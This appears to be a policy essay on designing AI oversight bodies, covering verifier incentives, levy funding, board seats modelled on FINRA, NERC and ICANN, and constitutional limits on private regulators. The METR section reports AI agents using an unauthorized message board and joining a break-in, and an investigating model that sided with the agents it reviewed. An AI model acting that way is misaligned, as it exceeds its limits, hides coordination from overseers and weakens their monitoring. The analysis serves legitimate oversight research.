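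European law required very little of TÜV, so its contract with PIP may not be why it missed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The certifier had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. A salaried state inspector who did the legal minimum could have missed the fraud too, and a German appeal court thought PIP had hidden it so well that nobody could have expected TÜV to find it.

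Payment still matters here because TÜV was allowed to do more than the minimum. A certifier that inspects its clients without notice and cuts open their products has higher costs and may lose business to one that doesn't. One scandal is not enough to establish how often this happens, or that it explains TÜV's choices.

French courts have since given certifiers a financial reason to inspect more carefully. In February 2023 an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of 16,555 euros each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That May, France's highest civil court ruled in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023) that a certifier that sees signs of a violation must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) describe two 2024 rulings to the same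 effect in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

An AI developer could deceive a verifier in a similar way, for example by handing over a safer version of a model than the one its own staff use. To catch this, a verifier would have to check without warning which model the developer is running. The FRONTIER Act would make surprise checks possible by giving licensed verifiers access to a company's records at any time. But a fixed fee and the hope of having its contract renewed each give a verifier a reason not to make them.

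### METR's free computing

OpenAI chose the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. METR took no fee for the work, but Wijk and colleagues disclose that they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models. They needed AI agents to read the transcripts OpenAI had given them of what its agents had done and thought. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for people to read in the time available.

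They needed more than money from OpenAI. By the last visit, the company was letting them run its models ten times faster than on the first. It also switched off the cybersecurity filters that had been interfering with the analysis. An outside donor could have paid for the credits, but only OpenAI could have raised the speed or switched off the filters.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that came with the free credits, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the agents' behavior seem more innocent than it was. They saw no case of it lying to them, but couldn't rule it out. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, treats the credits and the choice of model as a warning for the verifiers California is about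 to designate.

In a footnote to METR's account, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a difficult investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledge that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR charged nothing, but its need for future access created a version of the problem the Gujarat auditors faced because they needed future business.

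The report could still be accurate, and its findings reflect badly on OpenAI. It describes about 1,200 agents using an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joining the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more transcripts than it had at first. But it could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Without a second investigation on different terms, nobody can tell how much the relationship changed the report.

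OpenAI also engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The advisers added expertise, but OpenAI chose them too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators of serious enough incidents to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. Investigators with those guarantees would have much less need to stay on good terms with the company.

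The $400,000 is also a useful benchmark. In Gujarat, audit prices below the cost of taking measurements were a sign that auditors were making up the readings. If a firm offered to investigate a similar AI incident for $100,000, a supervisor should ask how it planned to read the transcripts for that price.

### One budget and three sources of money

An overseer can depend heavily on one payer. Suppose it employs 30 engineers at $1 million a year each, the figure Thomas uses as a benchmark. If other staff cost $10 million and computing and secure premises cost $20 million, it needs $60 million a year.

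The overseer supervises five developers, which spend $16 billion, $10 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $4 billion a year on computing, or $40 billion in total. Each probably belongs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Other customers of the same computing providers spend another $40 billion. All the spending figures are invented, and the result depends on them.

If client fees fund the body, the five developers pay in proportion to their size. The largest pays $24 million, or 40% of the budget, and the body loses all of it if that developer hires a rival overseer. If half of that fee covered work the body no longer has to do, it is still $12 million short, which is the pay of 12 of its 30 engineers.

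Under user fees, organizations that rely on the results also pay. If 300 banks, hospitals and insurers pay $100,000 each, they contribute $30 million, and the developers pay the other $30 million in the same proportions as before. The largest developer then pays $12 million, which the overseer would lose if that developer left. If 100 subscribers had joined mainly to learn about that developer's models, they might cancel too, and the loss would grow to $22 million, almost as much as under client fees.

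The third source is a levy on computing. Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Raising $60 million from $80 billion of spending would require a rate of 0.075%, or 75 cents per $1,000. If the largest provider sells 40% of the computing, it pays $24 million, as much as the largest client did. If that provider then closes and three-quarters of its business moves to other providers that pay the levy, only $8 billion of spending escapes it, and the body loses $6 million.

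| Source of the $60 million | Largest payer | It pays | Loss if it leaves | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client fees | Largest developer | $24 million | $24 million | 40% |
| User fees | Largest developer | $12 million | $12 million (or $22 million if other users follow) | 20% (or 37%) |
| Levy on computing | Largest computing provider | $24 million | $6 million | 10% |

The levy protects the body mainly because it is compulsory. Its largest payer is as big as under client fees, but a developer that dislikes a report can't cut off the money by hiring another auditor. It would have to move its computing beyond the levy's reach. If the largest developer moved all $16 billion of its computing, the body would lose $12 million, but the move would be extremely expensive for the developer.

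Thomas also likes the levy because it would raise money from foreign and open-weight models that run on American infrastructure. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing and develop models, so some of the companies paying the levy would also be under review. Other developers own their data centers, so the law would have to count computing that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise, the levy would fall on small developers that rent computing and miss large ones that build their own data centers. A university that uses the same chips to study the weather would also be charged, unless someone could separate AI computing from the rest.

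Even if a levy created a common fund to pay verifiers, they would still gain by being easy to work with as long as each developer picked its own. The FRONTIER Act leaves both choice and payment with the developer. It asks the Government Accountability Office to recommend ways of preserving verifiers' independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*. The results in Gujarat suggest that assigning verifiers to developers would be a good first recommendation.

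### Caps, floors and approval of the budget

A compulsory levy brings the opposite danger, because a body that can't lose its income has little reason to control its costs. Thomas would have the law set a maximum and a minimum for the levy, as percentages of spending on computing. The maximum would limit the body's growth, and the minimum would stop anyone from underfunding it.

In the example, limits of 0.05% and 0.1% would let the body collect between $40 million and $80 million a year. But the amount would rise and fall with spending on computing, which may have little to do with how much oversight costs. If spending doubled to $160 billion, even the minimum rate would raise $80 million, whether or not the body had more work. If spending halved, the maximum rate would raise only $40 million, a third less than the body needs. A law could add limits in dollars and let the body save in good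 years, as NAV CANADA does with its stabilization account.

The body would propose its own budget, and the supervisor would have to approve it. Somebody should have this power, because the companies that pay the levy can't take their business elsewhere if the body wastes their money. But a supervisor could also use it to punish an unwelcome finding, or refuse to fund an investigation in order to protect a favored developer. The minimum charge would help only if the body could spend what it collects without waiting for approval. Congress could keep last year's budget in force until the supervisor approves a new one, and let the supervisor rule only on the total, not on individual investigations. It could also require the supervisor to publish its reasons for any cut, so that the public would at least know when an overseer had lost money soon after criticizing someone powerful.

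## Who should sit on the board

Even a body with a guaranteed income can favor the industry it oversees if that industry controls its board. The board hires the chief executive, approves rules and proposes the budget. People who have built frontier models can tell which rules would work and which a developer could get around, but most of them have employers, shares or friends in the industry. People without such ties are freer to vote against the industry, but they may not notice when a proposed test is too easy. The securities industry ran FINRA's predecessor until a scandal in the 1990s. FINRA has had more public governors than industry ones since its creation, and in November 2026 it asked permission to reverse that.

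### The scandal behind FINRA's public majority

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers, called market makers, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied. The gap between the two prices therefore stayed at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth.

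The SEC concluded in August 1996 that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that market makers had undue influence over NASD's regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). For example, market makers disliked certain small firms that used Nasdaq's automatic order system to profit from out-of-date quotes. NASD put a lot of effort into policing those firms and much less into policing the market makers.

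To settle the case, NASD agreed to 14 undertakings with the SEC. It had to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board and main committees. It also had to keep an independent internal audit staff, reporting to a committee with an outsider majority, and spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Because NASD made these changes together, its later record can't show how much the new board members contributed.

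In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA's charter went slightly further than the SEC's order by requiring more public governors than industry ones, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* explains. The merger also reserved seven industry seats for firms of particular sizes, according to the Federal Register (2009).

### How FINRA fills its seats

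FINRA now lists 10 industry seats, 11 public seats and one seat for its chief executive on its board. Small firms elect three governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones from candidates its nominating committee recommends, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Anyone who collects enough signatures from member firms can also stand for an elected seat. In 2026 nobody did so for the open large-firm seat, so FINRA's nominee, Scott Curtis of the brokerage Raymond James, ran unopposed. He kept his seat and his position as chair, so an industry governor already leads the board.

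Small firms have long complained about their share of board seats. BrokeAndBroker's *Mean Spirited FINRA Must Respect Membership Median* estimates from 2017 figures that about 91% of FINRA's members are small and 5% are large, yet each group elects three governors. The imbalance is less unfair because large firms serve far more customers, but it shows that firms in the same industry can have different interests. An AI body would face the same problem in deciding how many votes to give a start-up compared with Google.

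The rules define public governors as people with no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization, and don't require them to represent anyone in particular. Heather Traeger, a public governor, is the chief lawyer of the Texas teachers' pension fund and was previously a partner at a corporate law firm and an SEC official. Dan Gallagher of the brokerage Robinhood, an industry governor, is a former SEC commissioner. It might be hard to tell from their careers alone which of them is the public governor.

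Lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers have criticized this arrangement for years. Their association, PIABA, argues in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry has substantial control over FINRA even with a public majority, and that the public governors may not truly represent ordinary investors. A FINRA spokeswoman replied that every governor, whatever their category, must serve "in an unbiased and objective manner", according to Financial Advisor's *PIABA Says Finra Governors Too Close to Member Firms*. That is the right standard, but if governors always met it, it would matter little which group had the majority.

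Others think the industry has too little control. Hester Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, written before she became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA no longer answers to brokers, as a real self-regulator would, or to the public, as a government agency would. An industry majority on the board would make FINRA more accountable to brokers but not to the public.

### The proposal of November 2, 2026

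FINRA wants to reduce the permitted size of its board from 16–25 members to 13–20. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and the chief executive would keep a separate seat. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. Bureaucracy Times reports that the industry could also have a majority on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. Only the audit committee would have to keep its public majority and a public chair.

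In its fact sheet *Modernizing FINRA's Governance Structure*, FINRA argues mainly that the old conflict of interest is gone, because NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006 and FINRA no longer regulates dealers on a market it owns. It also notes that professional staff, not member firms, now control enforcement decisions, and that members take no part in deciding disputed cases. It expects the new board to be more efficient, draw better on industry expertise and involve a wider range of firms.

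The point about Nasdaq is sound, but it covers only part of what went wrong. Market makers influenced how NASD regulated them. Firms that trade shares for customers still belong to FINRA, NASD's successor, and have reasons to want weak rules. Staff control of enforcement protects individual cases, but it helps less with rules and budgets, which the board approves. The board can also replace the chief executive, for whom the staff work.

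The argument about expertise doesn't support the proposal, because the industry would not gain any governors. It has ten now, and would have between seven and ten on a board with 12 to 19 seats besides the chief executive's and one or two more industry governors than public ones. The proposal can therefore raise the industry's share of the board only by removing public governors, and at the smaller sizes it would also reduce the number of people with industry experience. A smaller board may well make decisions faster, but FINRA could shrink its board and keep the public majority.

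FINRA needs the SEC's approval for the new by-laws and has applied separately for release from the 1996 undertaking on board seats. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page dates the notice November 10 and lists December 4 as the deadline for comments. The SEC has not yet ruled. By law it must normally act within 45 days of publishing the notice in the Federal Register, or by about the end of December, but it can extend a difficult case to 240 days, or until about July 2027.

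### Counting the votes

Public governors would hold between 41.7% (5 of 12) and 47.4% (9 of 19) of the seats other than the chief executive's. This small difference can change the result of a close vote.

FINRA's board now has 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Suppose an AI regulator copied that board, and its staff proposed that developers test every model before using it internally. With everyone voting, a rule needs 12 of the 22 votes to pass. If all the public governors supported the proposal and all the industry governors opposed it, it would pass only with the chief executive's vote. The industry governors couldn't pass a weaker rule over the public governors' opposition, even with the chief executive's vote.

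| Board | Industry | Public | Chief executive | Votes needed | What the industry can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA today | 10 | 11 | 1 | 12 | Neither pass a rule nor block one |
| Smallest proposed board | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 | Pass or block any rule |
| One seat below the largest | 10 | 8 | 1 | 10 | Pass or block any rule |
| Largest proposed board | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | Block any rule, but pass none |

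When industry governors outnumber public governors by two, they can outvote the public governors and the chief executive together. When they outnumber them by one, they can block any measure but need another vote to pass one. If the board could choose its own size within the limits, as boards often can, an industry group could gain full control by removing one public seat from the largest board. Legislators designing an AI body should therefore fix the number of seats as well as the proportions.

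The public governors' margin on FINRA's board is already thin. Earlier in 2026 FINRA reported 12 public seats, which would have been enough to win a vote on a board of 23 without the chief executive's support. With 11 of 22 seats, they can only tie. Governors don't vote in two solid groups, and many decisions have nothing to do with the division between public governors and the rest, so the count matters only for the few that do.

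The changes to committees may matter more than the votes of the full board. A nominating committee with three industry members and two public ones could choose the candidates for public seats, and a board with an industry majority would then appoint them. Without doing anything improper, the committee could prefer agreeable candidates to awkward ones, and after a few years the public governors might rarely disagree with the industry. A regulatory policy committee with the same balance could weaken or drop a rule before the full board considered it.

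A quorum rule can protect a minority. Under its by-laws, FINRA's regulatory subsidiary can't conduct business unless at least half its public directors are present. If the same rule applied to a 13-member board with five public governors, any three of them could stop a meeting by staying away. That would let them delay a bad decision, but they would still need other members' votes to pass a good rule.

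### An independent board with the industry outside it

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, requires its trustees, apart from its chief executive, to be independent of the companies that own, run or use the grid. Those companies sit on a separate Member Representatives Committee, which elects the trustees from candidates that a nominating committee proposes. The Member Representatives Committee divides its members into sectors, such as private utilities, cooperatives, generating companies, and large and small electricity customers. It adds Canadians if the ordinary elections return too few.

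The industry chooses the trustees but can't give them orders. A trustee who displeases the utilities may lose the next election, but that is a milder threat than losing a job at a utility. Federal law requires something like this arrangement, since the body must be independent of the industry and still give it a fair say in selecting directors.

An independent board isn't enough if the industry can stop a proposal from reaching it. NERC's industry participants vote on draft standards before the trustees do, and in 2010 FERC objected that they could use those votes to defeat standards it had ordered. NERC then gave its trustees a special power to proceed when a draft fails the industry vote. They first used it in August 2024, after voters had repeatedly rejected a draft on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during grid disturbances, and they adopted a revised version that October.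 An AI regulator whose members voted on draft tests would need a similar power from the beginning and couldn't wait 14 years to use it.

### Outsiders who can dismiss the board

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Since the US government gave up its role in 2016, ICANN has answered partly to its users. Its board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight, and three bodies, which represent address registries, national domains and other domain names, pick two each. Individual internet users pick one through the At-Large organization, and ICANN's president holds the last seat.

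The three bodies just mentioned, At-Large, and an advisory committee of governments form what ICANN calls the Empowered Community. They can reject the budget and must approve changes to the most important by-laws. They can remove a director whom the nominating committee chose if three of the five groups agree and no more than one objects. If four agree, they can dismiss every director except the president.

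The groups that can dismiss ICANN's board never used that power in the first eight years they had it. The threat of dismissal may have influenced directors anyway, or the groups may have found it too hard to agree. The groups also leave out many people whom ICANN's decisions affect. In 2019 the organization behind the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion, and charities with .org addresses protested. ICANN's board refused consent in April 2020, about two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. The protests probably influenced the board, but the attorney general, unlike the charities, had legal authority over ICANN.

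Letting outside groups dismiss an AI body's directors would be most useful when the board had stopped doing its job, but it could also be dangerous. If two of five such groups were made up of developers, they could protect a lenient board by objecting to its dismissal. If three were, they could remove a strict director unless both of the other groups objected.

### Two majorities for each new governor

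Thomas calls the board perhaps the most consequential choice in the design of an AI regulator. He wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member developers would elect the industry governors, because giving each developer a seat would make the board unwieldy. With 12 developers, a lead of two would require 14 independent governors, for a board of 26. If politics required it, he would accept a seat for each founding company at first, but he would have the law require elections once membership passed a set number.

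The independent majority also guards against alliances among the developers. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so two companies that look like rivals may sometimes vote together.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would then need a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. Suppose the board has five industry governors and eight independent ones, and one independent governor's term ends. The replacement needs three of the five industry votes and four of the seven remaining independent votes. The supervisor could veto the winning candidate, but the appointment wouldn't need its approval, so it couldn't leave a seat empty by doing nothing.

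Three industry governors could turn the independent governors' 8 to 5 majority into a tie by rejecting every candidate until three independent seats were vacant. Thomas's terms would be staggered and longer than four years, so this would take time, but a patient industry might manage it. The simplest remedy is to let governors stay until their successors take office, as FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) provides for elected governors. Delay would then leave the independent majority intact. But independent governors could abuse that rule too, by rejecting their successors to stay in office, so the law should probably let the supervisor fill a seat after a year.

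Thomas would let only the board remove a governor, to protect governors from a president who dislikes their decisions, but then nobody outside could dismiss a board that had become lazy or captured. FINRA's board is likewise the "sole judge" of whether there is enough cause to remove a governor, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to By-Laws on NAC Member Removal*. There would be no sitting independent governors to approve the first ones, so Thomas would have the law name them, or create a committee of industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives to select them.

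| Body | Who chooses the independent or public members | Who can end their service | Who has no vote on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The board | The board | Small investors and brokers' employees, as groups |
| NERC | A committee of members | The same committee, by not re-electing them | Utilities; customers; grid workers |
| ICANN | A nominating committee and several communities | Those communities | Governments, which have a non-voting liaison |
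| Thomas's AI body | Industry and independent governors, voting separately | The board | Foreign developers; workers; the public, as a group |

### Whether board members change decisions

Medical boards, which license and discipline American doctors, are probably the closest case researchers have studied. Doctors dominate most of them, but many also have public members, in proportions that vary by state. Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared the boards' disciplinary records from 1993 to 2003 in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010). Boards with more staff disciplined doctors more often, as did boards organizationally independent of the state government, but public members made no apparent difference.

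More discipline isn't always better, and few boards had enough public members to outvote the doctors, so the study shows fairly little about the effect of a public majority. It does suggest that a few outsiders make very little difference if they depend on others for their information.

After the Enron scandal, new American rules forced many companies to appoint more outside directors to their boards. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, used this change to study how outside directors affect a company's performance. Adding them improved performance when information about the company was easy to get, and worsened it when information was hard to get. The researchers judged how easy it was partly by how many analysts followed a company and how accurately those analysts forecast its profits.

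Profit is a poor measure of how well a regulator protects the public, and an outside director who costs a company money may be doing exactly what a regulator's board needs. But information about frontier models is extremely hard to obtain and understand. Independent governors who can't understand a test result will tend to follow the staff, or whichever industry governor explains it most confidently.

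Thomas would leave the drafting and testing to the staff, so that governors need less technical knowledge and only have to judge what the staff bring them. Hassabis would like winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, on the board, but Thomas thinks a governor should be more like an activist investor, someone used to questioning managers who know more about the business. He also proposes a committee of the developers' safety officers, modeled on one of NERC's technical committees, that could speak directly to the board. It could warn governors of a danger that managers would rather not discuss, though its members would still work for the developers.

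I would also give the independent governors a few analysts of their own, whom neither the chief executive nor the industry governors could dismiss. Hiring three engineers for this at $1 million each would cost 5% of the $60 million budget in the earlier example. They may do more for the public than two extra governors who have to rely on the industry's account of the evidence.

### Who speaks for everyone else

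A governor who is independent of developers may still know nothing about the people a model might harm. A retired judge, for example, may not know how a hospital uses AI or what a software failure does to a small bank. A board can get this knowledge by reserving seats for outside groups, as NAV CANADA does for unions, or by letting such groups nominate candidates. For an AI body, these groups might include hospitals, insurers, unions and consumer organizations.

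If outside groups elect governors, someone has to decide which groups qualify, and an administration could choose friendly ones. The elected governors may also see their job as representing the group that elected them. A union's governor, for example, might care more about jobs than about biological weapons, which would distract a board whose task is to prevent catastrophes. It seems better to let each group nominate several candidates and have the independent governors choose among them. The groups would get people they trust onto the board without controlling how those people vote, and the industry would have no part in the choice.

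People abroad are the hardest to include. An epidemic that began with an American model would spread to other countries, yet none of the American plans gives foreigners a vote. Thomas has good reason to exclude foreign developers, since governors may need to see secret test results. That reason applies less to a close ally's public testing office, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which already examines unreleased American models. Such an office could send a liaison who spoke at meetings but didn't vote, as governments do at ICANN. The liaison would leave the room when the board discussed American secrets.

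## How much power the law lets a private body hold

Developers can agree by contract to give an outside evaluator as much access as they like. But a private body that writes binding rules, fines companies or keeps models off the market uses powers that the US Constitution gives to Congress, the president and the courts. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand such powers to a private body. Broadly, the body may help a public agency but must stay under that agency's control.

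Until recently, few lawyers gave the doctrine much thought. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) described it as "dead to both academia and the courts". A brokerage facing expulsion from FINRA and thousands of people in horseracing have since helped revive it.

### From coal to telephone subsidies

In 1935 Congress let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with miners' representatives on hours and wages that would bind every other producer. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it let some companies regulate their unwilling competitors.

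The Court upheld a later coal law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Under that law, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under these two cases, Congress could let the leading AI developers propose a testing rule to the Department of Commerce, but couldn't let them impose it on a start-up that objected.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private non-profit estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telephone companies must pay. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC makes the final decision, appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can review its actions afresh.

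Alpine Securities, a brokerage, sued when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled firm has to close its securities business, and winning an appeal later can't undo that, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other sanctions alone. One judge would have halted the whole proceeding.

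Blocking a model is less drastic than expulsion, since a large developer can keep selling its older models while it appeals. But a start-up with only one product might not survive the wait. Congress could avoid the problem by treating a private body's refusal as a recommendation that the supervisor must confirm within a few days. The FRONTIER Act already leaves emergency suspensions to the Secretary of Commerce.

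### Who really enforces the rules of horseracing

In 2020 Congress recognized a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervises it. At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it couldn't question the authority's views.

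For that reason the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, struck the law down in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, much like the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The courts disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026) points out in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority and its contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search property and impose fines before the FTC has any say. The authority can also sue for an injunction, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision.

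In one case Duncan describes, the authority's investigators searched a trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left there. The authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the commission declined to review it. Duncan compares the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterward. Everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

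The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Its chief judge wrote that the authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement", as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports. The FTC can make rules about how the authority investigates and can review every sanction from scratch.

The federal government agrees with the Sixth Circuit. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the Solicitor General's office gives the example of a rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. The authority watches a video of the race and penalizes the jockey. The FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself, so the authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation. Because the challengers attacked the whole statute, the government needs to show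 only that some uses of it are lawful.

The two examples differ mainly in how much happens before the agency gets involved. The agency can correct a mistaken reading of a video, but it can't undo a search. In AI oversight, examining test results that a developer has already filed is more like watching the video. Demanding employees' private messages or a copy of an unreleased model is more like searching the trailer, and a supervisor should probably approve it first.

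The courts also disagree about whether the FTC could fix the problem by rule, for example by requiring the authority to get permission before it sues. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC has wide power to limit enforcement. Duncan replies that an agency can't rewrite the division of powers in a statute. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by putting the permission requirement in the statute.

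The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold. In August 2026 the Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court to take that case and settle the disagreement. Until the justices do, anyone drafting an AI bill would be wise to satisfy the stricter court.

### The argument that FINRA itself is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thinks closer supervision would not be enough. Its lawyer Morgan (2026) relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause instead of the nondelegation doctrine in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. The clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones.

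Morgan argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it writes regulations, examines brokers and enforces federal law, yet none of its leaders took office in a way the Constitution allows. Morgan says a copy of FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional for the same reason. The foundation made this argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

The nondelegation cases are about who has the final say, so they don't resolve Morgan's objection, which is about who appointed the decision-makers. But the Fifth Circuit rejected a very similar argument in the same decision that struck down the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. It applied a test the Supreme Court had used in 1995 to decide whether Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, for governmental purposes,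 and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority failed the test because its founders set it up under Delaware law and it picks its own board.

FINRA, which was formed through a merger and appoints most of its own governors, would probably count as private too. An AI regulator might not if Congress created it and, to prevent capture, let the Secretary of Commerce choose most of its board. It would then look more like the PCAOB, which is legally private but whose members the SEC appoints. In a 2010 Supreme Court case over the PCAOB's structure, both sides agreed that it was part of the government.

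The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the Fifth Circuit used the wrong test. In Cato's view, people are federal officers if they hold a continuing position with significant authority under federal law, whatever the legal form of their employer. Otherwise, it argues, Congress could escape the Appointments Clause by setting up a corporation. A 2007 Justice Department opinion supports this reading. Duncan answers that the cases Cato's side relies on involved people already in government, and that the nondelegation doctrine prevents such evasion by keeping private bodies subordinate.

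Cato's argument has some force, since a developer facing a large fine would care little whether the body imposing it was technically a corporation. But Morgan presents the point as settled when the Supreme Court has not decided it, and the court in the Alpine case didn't rule on the appointments question either.

Even if the Supreme Court adopted Morgan's view, Congress could create an AI regulator with a board and funding from an industry levy. The president or the Secretary of Commerce would have to appoint its leaders, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board. Developers could then no longer elect governors who exercise federal authority, and the body would lose much of its independence from the administration.

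### What a lawful design seems to need

If a private body's rules bind companies, a public agency should approve them before they take effect and be able to change them if it disagrees with the policy. The agency should review penalties afresh, and before they take effect if they would be hard to reverse. It should also be able to investigate and punish violations itself. Under the Fifth Circuit's stricter view, the agency probably also needs to control the body's searches and lawsuits.

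*Carter Coal* also raises a concern about fairness, that a company's rivals shouldn't have power over it. The challengers in the horseracing case made the same objection, but it failed because the statute bars people with a financial interest in the regulated horses from the authority's board, including its four industry seats. A Google executive voting on a penalty against Anthropic would have a much more obvious conflict of interest. An AI board with industry governors should at least keep them out of cases against individual companies.

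| Control by a public agency | Self-regulatory organization | Verifier that only reports | User-funded testing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving and changing rules | Needed for every binding rule | Government writes the standards that bind developers | Needed only if the law makes others follow the facility's rules |
| Reviewing penalties | Needed, and in advance for exclusion from the market | The verifier imposes none | Needed only if the facility can shut out companies that must use it |
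| Enforcing the law itself | Needed | Government does all the enforcement | Courts enforce ordinary contracts |

Self-regulatory organizations face the most legal risk because they may do everything in the first column. Thomas's plan lets the supervisor approve and edit rules, hear appeals and take enforcement action. The plan is weaker on removing governors, which only the board can do. Duncan counted the same feature against the horseracing authority, and contrasted it with the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors for cause. Thomas's plan would be easier to defend if it gave the supervisor that power, with a public hearing and an appeal to a court.

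The organization would also need to replace outdated tests quickly. In *Consumers' Research*, the private estimates had no legal effect until the FCC accepted them, so a new test that bound developers before the supervisor had seen it could be challenged in court. But the FCC's rules treat the estimates as accepted if the agency does nothing for 14 days. A similar objection period might be enough for a new set of break-in tasks, particularly if the supervisor had already approved the pass mark and the method for choosing tasks. Changing the pass mark is a policy decision and should get a full review.

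Licensed verifiers that only report raise far fewer legal problems, because officials decide what to do with their findings. Their right of access is most open to challenge, since Duncan treats searching property and compelling evidence as executive powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to open its records to a verifier it chose, but only the government could seek penalties for a refusal. If the state assigned verifiers, the access would be less voluntary, and it would be more important to let developers object to an official about a particular demand. In California, the state's own constitution would mostly govern this question, because the federal doctrine concerns federal power.

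However, a verifier that only writes reports can still end up making the decision. If the law banned any model without a favorable report, the verifier would effectively control which models could enter the market. The government could keep that control by letting developers appeal unfavorable reports to an official who must decide quickly.

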